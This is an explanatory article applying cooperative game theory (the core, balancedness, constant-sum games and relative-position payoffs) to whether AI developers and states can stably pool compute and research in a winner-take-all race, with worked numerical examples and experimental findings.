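# Relative-position payoffs and empty cores in winner-take-all AI races

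## What does it mean for an agreement to pool AI resources to have an empty core?

Companies and governments that build advanced AI can pool compute, data, research, models or safety work by putting them under joint use or joint control. Pooling can avoid duplicate training runs and spread the cost of safety research, but the members must agree on how to divide what the pool produces. In cooperative game theory, which studies groups able to sign binding agreements, the *core* is the set of divisions that no subgroup would do better by leaving. If the core is empty, no such division exists, so under any terms the parties choose, some subgroup would do better by leaving.

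AI developers and states may care about being ahead of their rivals as well as about what they gain, and some may expect the leader to take nearly everything. Either this concern or this expectation can empty the core of an agreement that would otherwise hold. Game theorists developed the tools for analyzing such cases to study firms, voters and traders, and using them takes little more than addition.

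### What a coalition is worth

A coalition is any group of players who agree to act together, and the coalition of all players, written N, is the grand coalition. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can secure and divide among themselves. A single number is enough to describe what a coalition can achieve only if payoff is transferable, meaning that members can split the total however they choose, as they can with money. This assumption may not hold for AI partners. They can easily transfer cash, equity and computing time to one another, but a state that feels less secure may not accept any of these as compensation.

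Suppose three equal developers, A, B and C, each earn 3 if they work separately. If two pool their resources, the pair earns 7 in total and the outsider earns 2. If all three pool, they earn 12 in total.

| Arrangement | Pool earns | Each outsider earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | no pool | 3 | 9 |
| Two pool | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| All three pool | 12 | no outsider | 12 |

In this example, a two-way pool leaves the total payoff unchanged because the pair gains 1 and the outsider loses 1. Only the three-way pool increases the total.

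A game is superadditive if any two separate groups are worth at least as much merged as apart: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, give the usual reason for assuming this: a merged group can always "coordinate by choosing not to coordinate". The three-developer game is superadditive. A pair earns 7, more than the 6 that two developers earn separately, and all three together earn 12, more than a pair's 7 plus the 3 that a lone developer earns at best. Superadditivity can fail when merging two organisations costs more than it yields, in which case pooling reduces the total payoff, however the members divide it.

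A game is essential if the grand coalition is worth more than the sum of what its members get alone. Here 12 exceeds 9, so there is a surplus to share.

### Blocking and the core

Suppose the grand coalition proposes to pay each player i an amount x(i), with the payments adding up to v(N). A coalition S blocks the proposal if v(S) is larger than its members' total payments, because they could leave, split v(S) and all be better off. The core is the set of proposals that no coalition blocks.

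An equal split gives each of the three developers 4. Any two of them receive 8 together inside the pool and would earn 7 outside it, and one alone would earn at most 3, so nobody has a reason to leave and the equal split is in the core. Many other divisions are also in the core. Any two developers must receive at least 7 between them, so the third can receive at most 5, and a split of 5, 4 and 3 meets every condition. A division in the core is stable but not necessarily fair. In the lecture notes *The Core*, two identical players earn 5 each alone and 20 together, and every split from 5 and 15 to 15 and 5 is in the core.

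Even when full pooling produces the most, there may be no stable way to divide the proceeds. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, give the case of three firms worth 120 together, where A and B alone are worth 100, A and C 80, B and C 70, and a single firm nothing. Suppose C proposes 40 each. A and B refuse, since they can take 50 each without C. C can then offer A a deal that gives A 60 and C 20. This leaves B with nothing and every reason to make the next offer. The bargaining has no natural end, even though the game is superadditive and 120 is the most that the firms can earn.

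If the value of the pair A and B falls from 100 to 90 and nothing else changes, the only stable division gives 50 to A, 40 to B and 30 to C, as *The Core* reports for the same numbers. So a modest change in what one pair can do by itself can determine whether a stable agreement exists.

### The Bondareva-Shapley condition

In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for a core to be non-empty. Shapley's version appeared in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). Suppose each player divides all its working time among coalitions, and every member of a coalition gives it the same share of their time. Each coalition then produces that share of its full-time value. The core is non-empty exactly when no such division of time produces more total value than the grand coalition working full time.

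In symbols, give each coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more. The weights are balanced if, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every balanced set of weights,

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N).

With three players the timetable that matters has each pair working half the time. A spends half its time with B and half with C, and likewise for the others. The condition becomes

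v(N) ≥ ½ [v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC)].

In a stable division, A and B must together receive at least v(AB), A and C at least v(AC), and B and C at least v(BC). Adding these requirements counts each player's share twice, and the shares total v(N), so 2v(N) must be at least v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC). The other balanced timetables for three players, such as one pair working full time beside a lone player, give only conditions that superadditivity already guarantees.

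For the three developers, half the sum of the pair values is 10.5. The pool earns 12, which is 1.5 more, so the core is non-empty. For Shinoda and Funaki's firms, half the sum is 125 but the pool earns only 120, so the core is empty. When the pair A and B earns 90, half the sum is exactly 120, so the core contains only one division.

The general argument that balancedness is necessary runs the same way. A division in the core gives each coalition at least its value. If we multiply each of these inequalities by the coalition's weight and add them up, each player's share appears with a total weight of 1. Proving that balancedness is also sufficient takes linear programming. The core is non-empty if the smallest total that gives every coalition at least its value is no more than v(N). By the duality theorem, this smallest total equals the largest sum that any balanced timetable can produce.

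Although there are infinitely many sets of weights, Ray explains in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* that it is enough to check a finite list, the balanced collections that contain no smaller balanced collection. As the number of players increases, the list grows quickly and becomes less intuitive. In one four-player collection, player 1 spends a third of the time working with each of the others, and those three spend their remaining two thirds working together. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, generated the complete list for up to seven players.

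Ray's notes also give a much simpler test for equal players. The core is non-empty if and only if the grand coalition earns at least as much per head as every smaller coalition. The developers earn 4 per head in the full pool, 3.5 in a pair and at most 3 alone, so the core is non-empty. If the full pool earned only 10, it would still earn more in total than any other arrangement, but only about 3.33 per head. The core would then be empty, because under any division some pair could earn more by leaving.

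These tests all depend on v(N), the value of the grand coalition, which in AI is the hardest number to know because nobody has seen what a full pool of leading developers would produce. Conitzer and Sandholm found that working out this value is also what makes the problem computationally hard. Deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete, which in practice means intractable for large cases, when one must derive the grand coalition's value from the values of smaller groups. The problem becomes easy if that value is included in the input.

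### What the outsiders do

In the standard theory, a coalition's value depends only on its own members. That is not true here, because a lone developer earns 3 if its two rivals stay apart and 2 if they pool. This is a game in partition function form, where a coalition's value also depends on how the other players group. To determine whether a coalition would leave, an analyst must first specify how its members expect the remaining players to group.

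*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) sets out the usual assumptions about how outsiders respond when some members leave an agreement. The most pessimistic is that the outsiders will do whatever hurts the leavers most. The gamma conjecture assumes that the outsiders break up and each act alone, while the delta conjecture assumes that they stay together as one group. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instead let the leavers assign a probability to each possible grouping of the outsiders and act on the expected value.

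In the example, two developers who leave together face only one outsider, so their value is 7 under any of these assumptions about grouping. A developer who leaves alone and puts probability p on its rivals staying together expects 3 − p. If the division is 5, 5 and 2, the developer receiving 2 stays if it expects the others to remain pooled, since leaving would also bring it 2, but leaves if it expects them to split up, since it would then get 3. The equal split survives on either view because it gives each developer 4, which is more than leaving alone would bring.

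The assumption about how the others respond to a departure can also decide whether the core is empty. In the example, a merger among outsiders hurts the player who is alone, which is a negative externality. If the externality were positive, perhaps because the pair published safety methods that everyone could use, the outsider might earn 4.5 instead of 2. A developer sure that the others would stay together would then need at least 4.5 to remain in the pool. Three such demands total 13.5, more than the 12 available, so the core is empty. If every developer expects a departure to break up the whole pool, each can count on only 3 alone, and the equal split of 4 each is stable again. If p is the probability that the others stay together, the expected payoff from leaving is 3 + 1.5p, which exceeds 4 when p is above 2/3.

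Conitzer and Sandholm mention a reading of v(S) as what the members of S can guarantee themselves no matter what outsiders do, which means assuming that outsiders respond in the way that is worst for S. Ray objects that outsiders have no reason to be so hostile. Punishing a breakaway group may cost them money, and the group need not believe a threat that would hurt those who carry it out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, saw the difficulty themselves. They noted that harming an opponent is the same as helping oneself only when one side's gain is the other's loss.

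### What follows from an empty core, and what does not

An empty core means that however the grand coalition divides its value, some subgroup could do better by breaking away. The parties may still reach a deal, as laboratory experiments show fairly clearly. In *Equal division among the few* (Funaki, Sol and Willinger, 2021), groups of three bargained over 300 points for all three or 260 for any two. Keeping every pair from breaking away would take 390 points, half the sum of the pair values, so the core is empty by a wide margin. A randomly chosen player proposed a coalition and a split, and if someone refused, the turn passed to another player. A variant added 100 points to everyone's payoff, which left the incentives unchanged but gave an excluded player 100 points instead of none. Across both versions, 719 of 720 groups reached a deal. In 623 of them two players shut out the third, and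 only 96 formed the full coalition.

Pairs made up 78 percent of outcomes when the outsider got nothing and 95 percent when the outsider got 100. Funaki and colleagues suggest that players felt less guilty about leaving out someone who would still earn something.

Leng, in *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, compared games with and without a core. In every game, all three players could share 150 points. They did so 14 and 7 percent of the time in two games with an empty core, 43 and 25 percent in two games whose core held a single division, and about 90 percent where the core was large and pairs could earn little on their own. Yet the empty-core games were the least likely to end without any deal. At most 0.14 percent of them did, compared with 4 to 6 percent of the games with a large core. The empty-core games also tended to finish soonest, at around 19 seconds in the later rounds,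 though not all of the timing differences were statistically significant. Shinoda and Funaki, who let players make offers in any order, also found that the full coalition was much more likely to form when a core existed.

The typical result of an empty core, at least among students playing for small sums, is a quick deal that excludes someone. For AI, that would look like a two-party alliance with a rival outside it. The extra value of the full pool would be lost, but an empty core doesn't imply that the alliance and the rival would then fight. One limit of the experiments is that an accepted proposal ended the round in Funaki and colleagues' game, so nobody could sign and defect later, as a partner in a long AI project could.

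In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), the economist Ronald Coase examined a case involving two polluting factories and a laundry, which Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen had constructed to show that bargaining can fail to reach the efficient outcome. The three firms together could earn $40,000 per period if both factories closed, but they would need $41,000, half the sum of the pair values, to divide the earnings so that no pair could gain by leaving. Any three-way deal was therefore open to a breakaway and, Aivazian and Callen argued, to endless renegotiation. Coase accepted the arithmetic but worked through the rounds of renegotiation and found that each firm earned less on average from the shifting two-way deals than from the three-way deal. He concluded that all three would agree to a contract with penalties for leaving. In his example, the laundry would owe $20,000 per period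 to a factory that it cut out. The laundry and its remaining partner could earn $36,000 as a pair, but after the penalty they would keep $16,000, far less than their share of the full agreement.

Coase's answer avoids the empty core by changing the values of the coalitions, but it does not disprove that the core was empty under the original values. It also depends on somebody being able to collect the penalty. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, show that a damaged reputation can have a similar effect if each broken agreement makes the next one more costly to reach. They add that this keeps a full coalition together once it exists but does not guarantee that it will form.

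### Prizes and relative position

A *winner-take-all prize* is a reward that goes entirely to whoever finishes first, so a close second is worth no more than last place. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A developer or state that expects advanced AI to confer such an advantage has reason to treat the race as winner-take-all, even if the technology would also produce ordinary profits for several firms.

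A *relative-position payoff* is one that falls when rivals do better. The weight β measures how much a player subtracts from its own payoff for each unit of its rivals' average payoff:

relative payoff = own payoff − β × (average payoff of rivals).

At β = 0 only absolute gains count, as in the example so far. At β = 1 only the difference counts, so an equal split of 4 each and staying separate on 3 each are both worth zero to every developer. The equal split was stable because of absolute payoffs, and enough concern for relative position empties the core even though the pool still earns 12.

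## Why does a constant-sum game with three or more players have an empty core?

If developers care only about their lead over rivals, their payoffs always add up to zero, because every unit one gains counts against the others. Suppose two of the three developers in the example pool and earn 7 while the outsider earns 2. If the pair splits its earnings equally, each member has 3.5 against a rival average of 2.75, a lead of 0.75. The outsider trails its rivals' average by 1.5. In relative terms, the pair is worth 1.5 and the outsider −1.5, and a pool of all three is worth 0 however much it earns.

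This is a constant-sum game, in which whatever one coalition gains, the players outside it lose. If N∖S stands for everyone outside S, then for every coalition S

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N).

In a zero-sum game, v(N) is 0. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with zero-sum games because these involve only dividing the total, not increasing it. They later extended the theory to constant-sum games. This is a small step because adding a fixed amount to each player's payoff turns one kind of game into the other without changing anyone's incentives. A winner-take-all prize produces a constant-sum game if someone always wins it and its size does not depend on who does.

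### The proof

The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea of the core in 1881. *The Core*, like most sources, credits the modern definition to Donald Gillies in the 1950s, but Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley gave it first, in 1955. The modern definition allows a short proof that a constant-sum game has an empty core.

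Suppose a division x is in the core of a constant-sum game, and let x(S) be the total it gives to the members of a coalition S.

1. The members of S stay only if x(S) is at least v(S).
2. The players outside S stay only if x(N∖S) is at least v(N∖S).
3. The two payments add up to v(N), and so do the two minimum demands. Neither side can receive more than its minimum without pushing the other below its own, so x(S) equals v(S) exactly.
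4. The same argument applies to every coalition, including each player alone. Every player therefore receives exactly v(i), the amount it gets alone, and the value of any coalition is just the sum of these amounts.

By step 4, v(N) is the sum of what the players get alone. In an essential game v(N) is larger than that sum, so an essential constant-sum game has an empty core.

The argument also works one player at a time. In any game, a core division can give player i at most its marginal contribution, v(N) − v(N∖i), because otherwise the other players would do better without i. In a constant-sum game this marginal contribution is exactly v(i), so no player can receive more than it is worth alone. The three developers are worth −1.5 each alone, or −4.5 in total, while the full pool is worth 0. Giving any developer part of this 4.5 surplus would give the other two a reason to leave, so the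 core is empty.

So in any game, the core is empty if the marginal contributions add up to less than v(N). *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) proves the converse for games in which a form of increasing returns holds between coalitions that differ by at least three players. *Core nonemptiness for 2/3-convex games* (2026) notes that these include every superadditive three-player game, so adding up the marginal contributions is enough to determine whether such a game has a stable division.

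The theorem requires the game to be essential. If three players have separate incomes that no alliance can change, the game is constant-sum but alliances create no surplus, and its core contains the one division that gives each player its own income.

### The three-player majority game

In the simplest essential case, three players compete for a prize of 1, which any two of them can take. A player alone gets 0, and all three together get 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern begin their chapter on three-person games with this example, the "simple majority game". For a division to be stable, each pair would have to receive at least 1, which would take a total of at least 1.5, more than the prize.

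Suppose someone proposes an equal split among A, B and C. A and B can each get more by dropping C, and C can then win B back with a better offer.

| Proposal | Made by | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | everyone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First breakaway | A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Counter-offer | B and C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Next counter-offer | A and C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
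| Back to the first breakaway | A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each breakaway gives both of its members more than the previous proposal did, yet after three moves the players are back where they started. No division of the prize would end the cycle, because some player always receives a positive amount, which leaves the other two with less than 1 between them, so they can both gain by breaking away.

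Von Neumann and Morgenstern say that one division dominates another if some group prefers it and can enforce it. They point out that domination can run in a circle because a different group enforces each step, much as chess players in a tournament can each beat the next. Abe (2018), in *A New Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Core*, shows that a non-empty core is always the same as the set of undominated divisions. A condition in the same argument makes the two sets equal in every superadditive game, even when the core is empty. In such a game, an empty core means that for any division the players might choose, some other division dominates it.

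The cycle does not depend on side payments. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with players x, y and z in which each pair can produce only one division. When x and y pair up, x gets 2 and y gets 1. When y and z pair up, y gets 2 and z gets 1, and when z and x pair up, z gets 2 and x gets 1. Each player's preferred partner would prefer someone else, so the core is empty. If states cannot compensate one another for lost security, that would not by itself remove the instability.

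The core would not be empty if every winning coalition needed the same player. *Path coalitional games* (Aziz and Sørensen, 2011) notes that in a simple game, where each coalition either wins a prize of 1 or gets nothing, the core is non-empty only if some player has such a veto. Abe's proof starts from the fact that, in the core, the members of any winning coalition must receive the entire prize between them. If several coalitions can win, only players who belong to all of them can receive anything. Applying this to one winning coalition after another leaves a single player who could receive the prize. Without a veto, some winning coalition excludes that player too, so the core is empty.

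Suppose A controls an input that nobody can win without, but needs either B or C as a partner to win. The core then gives the whole prize to A, by a result that *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) describes as folklore. This game is not constant-sum, because nobody gets the prize if A stays out. In a constant-sum simple game, a player with a veto wins alone, because one side must win and the others cannot win without that player.

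### How far the game is from stability

Two empty cores can differ greatly in how much it would take to fix them. The *least core* measures how large a shortfall some coalition must tolerate. As Aziz and Sørensen define it, it consists of the divisions that satisfy

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S

for the smallest possible ε. In the majority game, the totals that the three pairs receive add up to 2, because each player belongs to two pairs. At least one pair therefore receives no more than 2/3, which is 1/3 short of the 1 it could take by leaving. The equal split leaves every pair exactly 1/3 short, so ε is 1/3. If breaking away cost a pair at least a third of the prize, perhaps through a penalty like the one in Coase's example, the equal split would be stable.

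Bachrach and colleagues define the *cost of stability* as the smallest outside payment, conditional on everyone staying in the grand coalition, that makes the core non-empty. If n players have one vote each and q votes win a prize of 1, the cost is n/q − 1. For three players and a quota of two, it is 1/2. The outside party raises the total to 1.5 and each player receives 0.5, so each pair gets the 1 it could have won by leaving. With five players and a quota of three, the cost rises to 2/3.

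In any essential constant-sum game with three players, the surplus g is v(N) minus the sum of what the players get alone. In the least core, each pair gets g/3 less than it could get on its own, and the cost of stability is g/2. For the three developers who care only about their lead, g is 4.5, so each pair falls short by 1.5 and the cost of stability is 2.25.

An outside payment can keep players together if they value the prize itself. But developers who care only about their lead would gain nothing from it, because a grant that raises all three payoffs equally leaves every lead unchanged, and an unequal grant helps one only by hurting the others. A penalty for leaving could still keep them together. If a breakaway pair had to give up 3 of the 7 it earns, its members would have 2 each, the same as the outsider, so leaving would give them no lead.

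### Superadditivity survives

The core is empty here even though merging never reduces what a group can secure. In a constant-sum game, the value v(S) of a coalition S is usually the payoff S can guarantee itself. Ray's objection to assuming hostile outsiders does not apply here, because the outsiders gain whatever S loses. S and the outsiders are therefore like the two players in a zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, S can guarantee itself v(S) and the outsiders can guarantee themselves the rest, whatever the other side does.

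The game is superadditive because groups that merge can keep using their separate strategies. Two developers are worth a total of −3 alone and 1.5 as a pair. That pair and the third developer have a total value of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, the same as the full pool.

Superadditivity can appear to fail if coalitions are assumed to have more hopeful expectations. A lone developer that expects its rivals to stay apart is worth 0 rather than −1.5. Adding this to the pair's 1.5 gives more than the full pool is worth, but both values cannot hold at once, because the pair's value assumes that those rivals have joined forces. Superadditivity actually fails only if pooling itself destroys value. More hopeful expectations also cannot make the core non-empty, because they can only raise what a coalition expects from leaving, while v(N) stays the same.

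What fails is balancedness. Take the n coalitions that each leave out one player, and let each of them work 1/(n − 1) of the time. Every player belongs to n − 1 of these coalitions, so this timetable fills its working time exactly. The coalition without player i is worth v(N) − v(i), and the timetable therefore produces

v(N) + [v(N) − Σ v(i)] / (n − 1).

The weighted sum of coalition values exceeds v(N) whenever the game is essential, which violates the Bondareva-Shapley condition. With three players, each pair has weight 1/2.

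In a superadditive game, a coalition and its outsiders are worth at least as much together as apart. In a constant-sum game the two amounts are equal, so breakaway groups are as strong as superadditivity permits. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives a milder case in which single players get nothing, each pair gets 3/4 and all three get 1. This game is superadditive and its core is also empty, but the total value falls by a quarter when a pair breaks away. Keeping all three players together requires half the sum of the pair values, which is 1.125, so an outside payment of 1/8 would be enough, compared with 1/2 in the majority game.

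### The stable set as another prediction

Players in such games may still settle on a division under von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, now usually called a *stable set*. This is a set of divisions in which none dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

In the majority game, one stable set contains three divisions:

- A and B get 1/2 each, and C gets 0.
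- A and C get 1/2 each, and B gets 0.
- B and C get 1/2 each, and A gets 0.

None of these three divisions dominates another, because moving from one to another makes only one player better off, and that player cannot win alone. Any other division of the prize leaves at least two players with less than 1/2. Those two can do better by pairing up and splitting the prize equally, so one of the three listed divisions dominates any other division.

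Although the set is stable as a whole, each division of the prize in it can be upset. If A and B have agreed to split the prize equally, C can tempt B with 0.6 and keep 0.4. A can then offer C an equal split, which leaves B with nothing. If B foresees this, B has some reason to refuse the 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpret a stable set as a "standard of behavior" that a society has come to accept, and they say that theory cannot be expected to show which alliance will form. The set does predict that two players will divide the prize equally and exclude the third. In experiments by Funaki and colleagues, two players usually shut out the third, which fits the predicted exclusion better than it fits an endless cycle.

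The same game has other stable sets, which makes the prediction less definite. In the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern call discriminatory, C receives a fixed amount below 1/2, and A and B may divide the rest in any way. So one accepted standard could exclude whichever player fails to find a partner, while another gives a particular player a fixed share from the start. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* shows that some games with 14 or more players have no stable set and an empty core.

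### Two players

The argument for an empty core fails with two players. The only player outside the coalition {A} is B, so constant sum means v(A) + v(B) = v(N). The game is therefore inessential, and its core contains a single division, in which each player gets what it would get alone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat two-person zero-sum games as the special case in which a single division can serve as the solution, because each player can secure its own amount by playing well. A third player makes an alliance possible. Colman recounts in *Multi-person cooperative games* that the sociologist Georg Simmel had noticed this difference earlier, observing that a pair contains no majority that could outvote an individual.

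If two equal developers care only about being ahead of each other, each gets a relative payoff of 0 whether they stay separate or pool and split equally. An agreement to pool would be stable, but they have no reason to make one because it would bring them nothing. Changing the split or penalizing departure would not help.

If two rivals can gain by cooperating, they can always divide the gain stably. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) notes that superadditivity and a non-empty core are equivalent for two players, but not for larger groups. Suppose pooling raises the value of a prize from 1 to 1.1, and the players care about the prize itself. Two equal rivals who each expect 0.5 on their own could take 0.55 each, and neither would have a reason to leave. In the three-player majority game, any two rivals could still break away and get 1 between them, so no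 division would be stable unless pooling raised the prize to at least 1.5.

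## How much concern for relative position does it take to empty the core?

The equal split of 4 each is stable when the three developers care only about what they earn, but no division is stable when they care only about their lead over rivals. In this example, the core becomes empty once β exceeds 0.4. At β = 0.4, each developer would give up 40 cents to take a dollar off its rivals' average payoff.

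The formulas and worked numbers for relative payoffs in this section are original derivations, but the payoff itself is not new. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, write it with a plus sign, so a positive weight means altruism and a negative one means envy or spite. They trace the form to Edgeworth, who considered only the altruistic case.

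### Payments between members

The standard theory assumes that a coalition's members can divide their total however they like. This assumption needs checking when payoffs are relative, because a payment from A to B makes A poorer and also makes one of A's rivals richer.

Suppose β is 0.4 and A pays B 1. A loses the 1, and its rivals' average rises by 0.5, which lowers A's relative payoff by a further 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total drop of 1.2. B's relative payoff rises by 1.2, because B gains the 1 and its rivals' average falls by 0.5. C's relative payoff stays the same because A and B still earn the same total.

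With n players, a payment of t moves t × (1 + β/(n − 1)) of relative payoff from the payer to the recipient. The coalition's total and every outsider's payoff stay the same. Members can therefore use payments to reach any division of their total relative payoff, so the core, the Bondareva-Shapley condition and the per-head test for equal players still apply. The argument requires payoffs that change in proportion to money. It fails for players who care only about their rank, because a payment too small to change the order does not affect their payoff.

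If the s members of a coalition S earn V in total and the outsiders earn W, the coalition's value in relative terms is

v(S) = V − β × [(s − 1)V + sW] / (n − 1).

A pair that earns 7 while the outsider earns 2 is therefore worth 7 − 5.5β.

### The threshold

For n equal players, let a_n be the payoff per head when everyone pools. If s players break away, let a_s be the payoff per head in their group, w_s the average payoff of the players they leave behind, and m_s the average payoff of a breakaway member's rivals. Those rivals include the member's own partners, so

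m_s = [(s − 1)a_s + (n − s)w_s] / (n − 1).

The value of w_s depends on whether the remaining players stay together or split up.

In the full pool with an equal split, each player has a relative payoff of a_n − βa_n. After a breakaway of size s, each leaver has a_s − βm_s. The core is non-empty exactly when the first amount is at least as large as the second for every s below n. Rearranging gives the threshold

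β* = the smallest value, over all s, of (a_n − a_s) / (a_n − m_s).

The core is empty once β exceeds β*. The formula for β* assumes that the core is non-empty at β = 0, so a_n is at least a_s for every s. It excludes any group size s for which m_s is at least a_n, because a group of that size would give up payoff by leaving without lowering its rivals' average.

The fraction is the payoff each member gives up by leaving, divided by how far its leaving lowers the average payoff of its rivals. In the example, each member of a breakaway pair earns 3.5 instead of 4, so it gives up 0.5. Its partner also loses 0.5 and the outsider loses 2, so its rivals' average falls by 1.25, from 4 to 2.75. The fraction is therefore 0.5/1.25, which means the member gives up 0.4 for each unit by which its rivals' average falls.

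A pair of developers gets a combined payoff of 8 − 8β inside the pool and 7 − 5.5β outside it, so the pair does better outside when β exceeds 0.4. A single developer has much less reason to leave. If its departure broke up the pool, everyone would earn 3, and leaving would pay only if β exceeded 1. If the other two stayed together, the leaver would earn 2 while they earned 3.5 each, and β would have to exceed 4. The threshold for emptying the core is therefore 0.4, however the remaining developers react.

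Most of the reduction in the rivals' average comes from the outsider's loss, so the threshold is sensitive to what the outsider earns. If exclusion left the outsider with nothing instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 0.22. If it could still earn the 3 it gets when everyone works separately, the threshold would rise to 0.67. A subsidy to the outsider or a cross-shareholding would raise the threshold partly by increasing the outsider's earnings.

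Enlarging the pool's output also raises the threshold, but it soon becomes an expensive way to buy stability.

| Weight on relative position, β | Smallest pool total that keeps the core non-empty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.75 |
| 0.99 | 233.25 |

At β = 0.9, three developers who earn a total of 9 working separately would need to more than triple their output by pooling. At β = 1, no output is large enough, because a larger pool leaves every lead unchanged.

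Three unequal players have a similar formula. Let V be what the full pool earns, P the sum of the three pairs' earnings, and W the sum of what the outsider earns in each of the three cases. For β below 1, the condition that has each pair working half the time becomes

β* = (V − P/2) / (V − P/4 − W/2).

In the version of Shinoda and Funaki's example that has a single stable division, V equals P/2, so the threshold is zero and any concern for relative position makes that division unstable. If the strongest pair earned 60 instead of 90, the threshold would be 0.22. A pool that barely passes the ordinary test for stability may therefore be of little use among even mildly competitive rivals.

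### Merging still pays up to β = 1

When β is above 0.4, the three developers cannot divide the pool stably, but the full pool still gives them a higher total relative payoff than any other arrangement. Each unit of payoff adds 1 to the relative payoff of the player who earns it and subtracts β/(n − 1) from that of each of the n − 1 others, so the players' relative payoffs always sum to (1 − β) times their total earnings. The full pool is worth 12 − 12β, while a pair and an outsider are together worth 9 − 9β. The pool's total is larger for every β below 1, and the two totals are equal at β = 1.

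Two developers also still gain by merging. Their combined worth is 6 − 6β when all three developers work separately and 7 − 5.5β after the two merge, a gain of 1 + 0.5β that grows with their concern for position. So the game is superadditive for every β up to 1.

At β = 0.5, for example, the pool is worth 6 and gives each developer 2. A pair is worth 4.25, or 2.125 per member, and leaves the outsider with 0.25. The breakaway reduces the total relative payoff by a quarter, but the pair still gains by leaving because the outsider loses more than the total falls. At β = 1, the pair gets 1.5, the outsider gets −1.5 and the pool is worth 0, which is the zero-sum game from the previous section.

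When β exceeds 1, the pool's total falls below the totals for the other arrangements. At β = 2, for example, the pool is worth −12, while a pair and an outsider are together worth −9. Superadditivity therefore fails if pooling obliges the members to produce 12, though a pool that could let its members work separately would do so. Players with any positive β would give up some of their own payoff to hurt their rivals, but when β exceeds 1 they would give up more than one unit to take one unit from each rival.

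Dufwenberg and colleagues describe an extreme case they call a "hateful society", in which each of two people subtracts twice the other's well-being from their own. Leaving all goods unused is then efficient, because neither person can consume anything without making the other worse off. Dufwenberg and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that extra resources can always be divided so that everyone gains. Equal players in the β model meet this condition when β is below 1.

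When the level of rivalry is between 0.4 and 1, the developers would all benefit from a larger total but cannot divide it stably. A different failure occurs above 1, where they no longer want the larger total.

### When outsiders free-ride

At β = 1 the threshold formula reduces to a comparison between leavers and outsiders. A leaver's lead over its rivals is

a_s − m_s = (n − s)/(n − 1) × (a_s − w_s),

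which is positive whenever the breakaway group earns more per head than the players it leaves behind. The core therefore survives only if no breakaway group, of any size, ends up ahead of those it leaves behind.

This can happen when a coalition produces a public good, which outsiders can use without contributing. Suppose again that a pair publishes its safety methods, earning 7 while the outsider earns 4.5. Each member of the pair gets 3.5, and its rivals average 4, the same as in the full pool. Leaving lowers each member's payoff by 0.5 without lowering its rivals' average, so no pair would leave at any β.

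A single developer might still leave in order to free-ride on the other two. If it expects them to stay together, it earns 4.5 against their 3.5 and does better than in the equal split at every β. If it expects them to separate, it has 3 − 3β outside and 4 − 4β inside, and it stays for every β below 1. With a probability p that the others remain together, the equal split holds as long as

p ≤ (1 − β) / (1.5 − 0.5β).

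The limit is 2/3 at β = 0 (the earlier figure), 0.4 at β = 0.5, and zero at β = 1. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos derive similar conditions on what leavers believe about outsiders, for equal players under positive or negative externalities.

Whether the other two developers would stay together also depends on their concern for position. As a pair they have 7 − 8β, and if they separate they have 6 − 6β, so they prefer to separate once β exceeds 0.5. If β is below 0.5, they would keep publishing, and the free-rider's advantage empties the core. If β is above 0.5, they would rather stop cooperating than let the third developer get ahead, so the third developer has no reason to leave. Greater rivalry therefore makes the full pool stable for β between 0.5 and 1, provided that everyone can foresee this reaction.

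At exactly β = 1 the game is still zero-sum, but its core is not empty, because the proof that zero-sum games have empty cores applies only to essential games. A pair can avoid falling behind by refusing to cooperate, and a lone developer whose rivals respond this way gets 0, so every coalition is worth 0 and the game is not essential. The equal split is stable, but there is no surplus to divide, so the developers, like two rivals who care only about their lead, have no reason to form the pool.

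Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution agreements, where countries that stay out still benefit from the members' cuts. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* constructs a plan of pollution cuts and payments that no group of countries can improve on by leaving, given an assumption about how the other countries would react. The countries in that model care about their own welfare rather than their lead over others, so the result corresponds to β = 0.

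### Harm to those left out

The 0.4 threshold depends on the outsider losing when the pair leaves. Dufwenberg and colleagues instead define the core by letting a coalition rearrange its own resources while everyone else keeps what the original proposal gave them. If we apply this definition to the developers, the outsider keeps 4 when the pair leaves, and each leaver gets 3.5 − 3.75β, compared with 4 − 4β from staying. Leaving is then better only if β exceeds 2.

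Their assumption suits a market with many traders, where a few people who withdraw their goods barely affect the rest, but not a pool whose surplus exists only when all three take part. Once the pair has left with 7, the third developer cannot earn 4. Dufwenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can leave outsiders with plans they cannot carry out.

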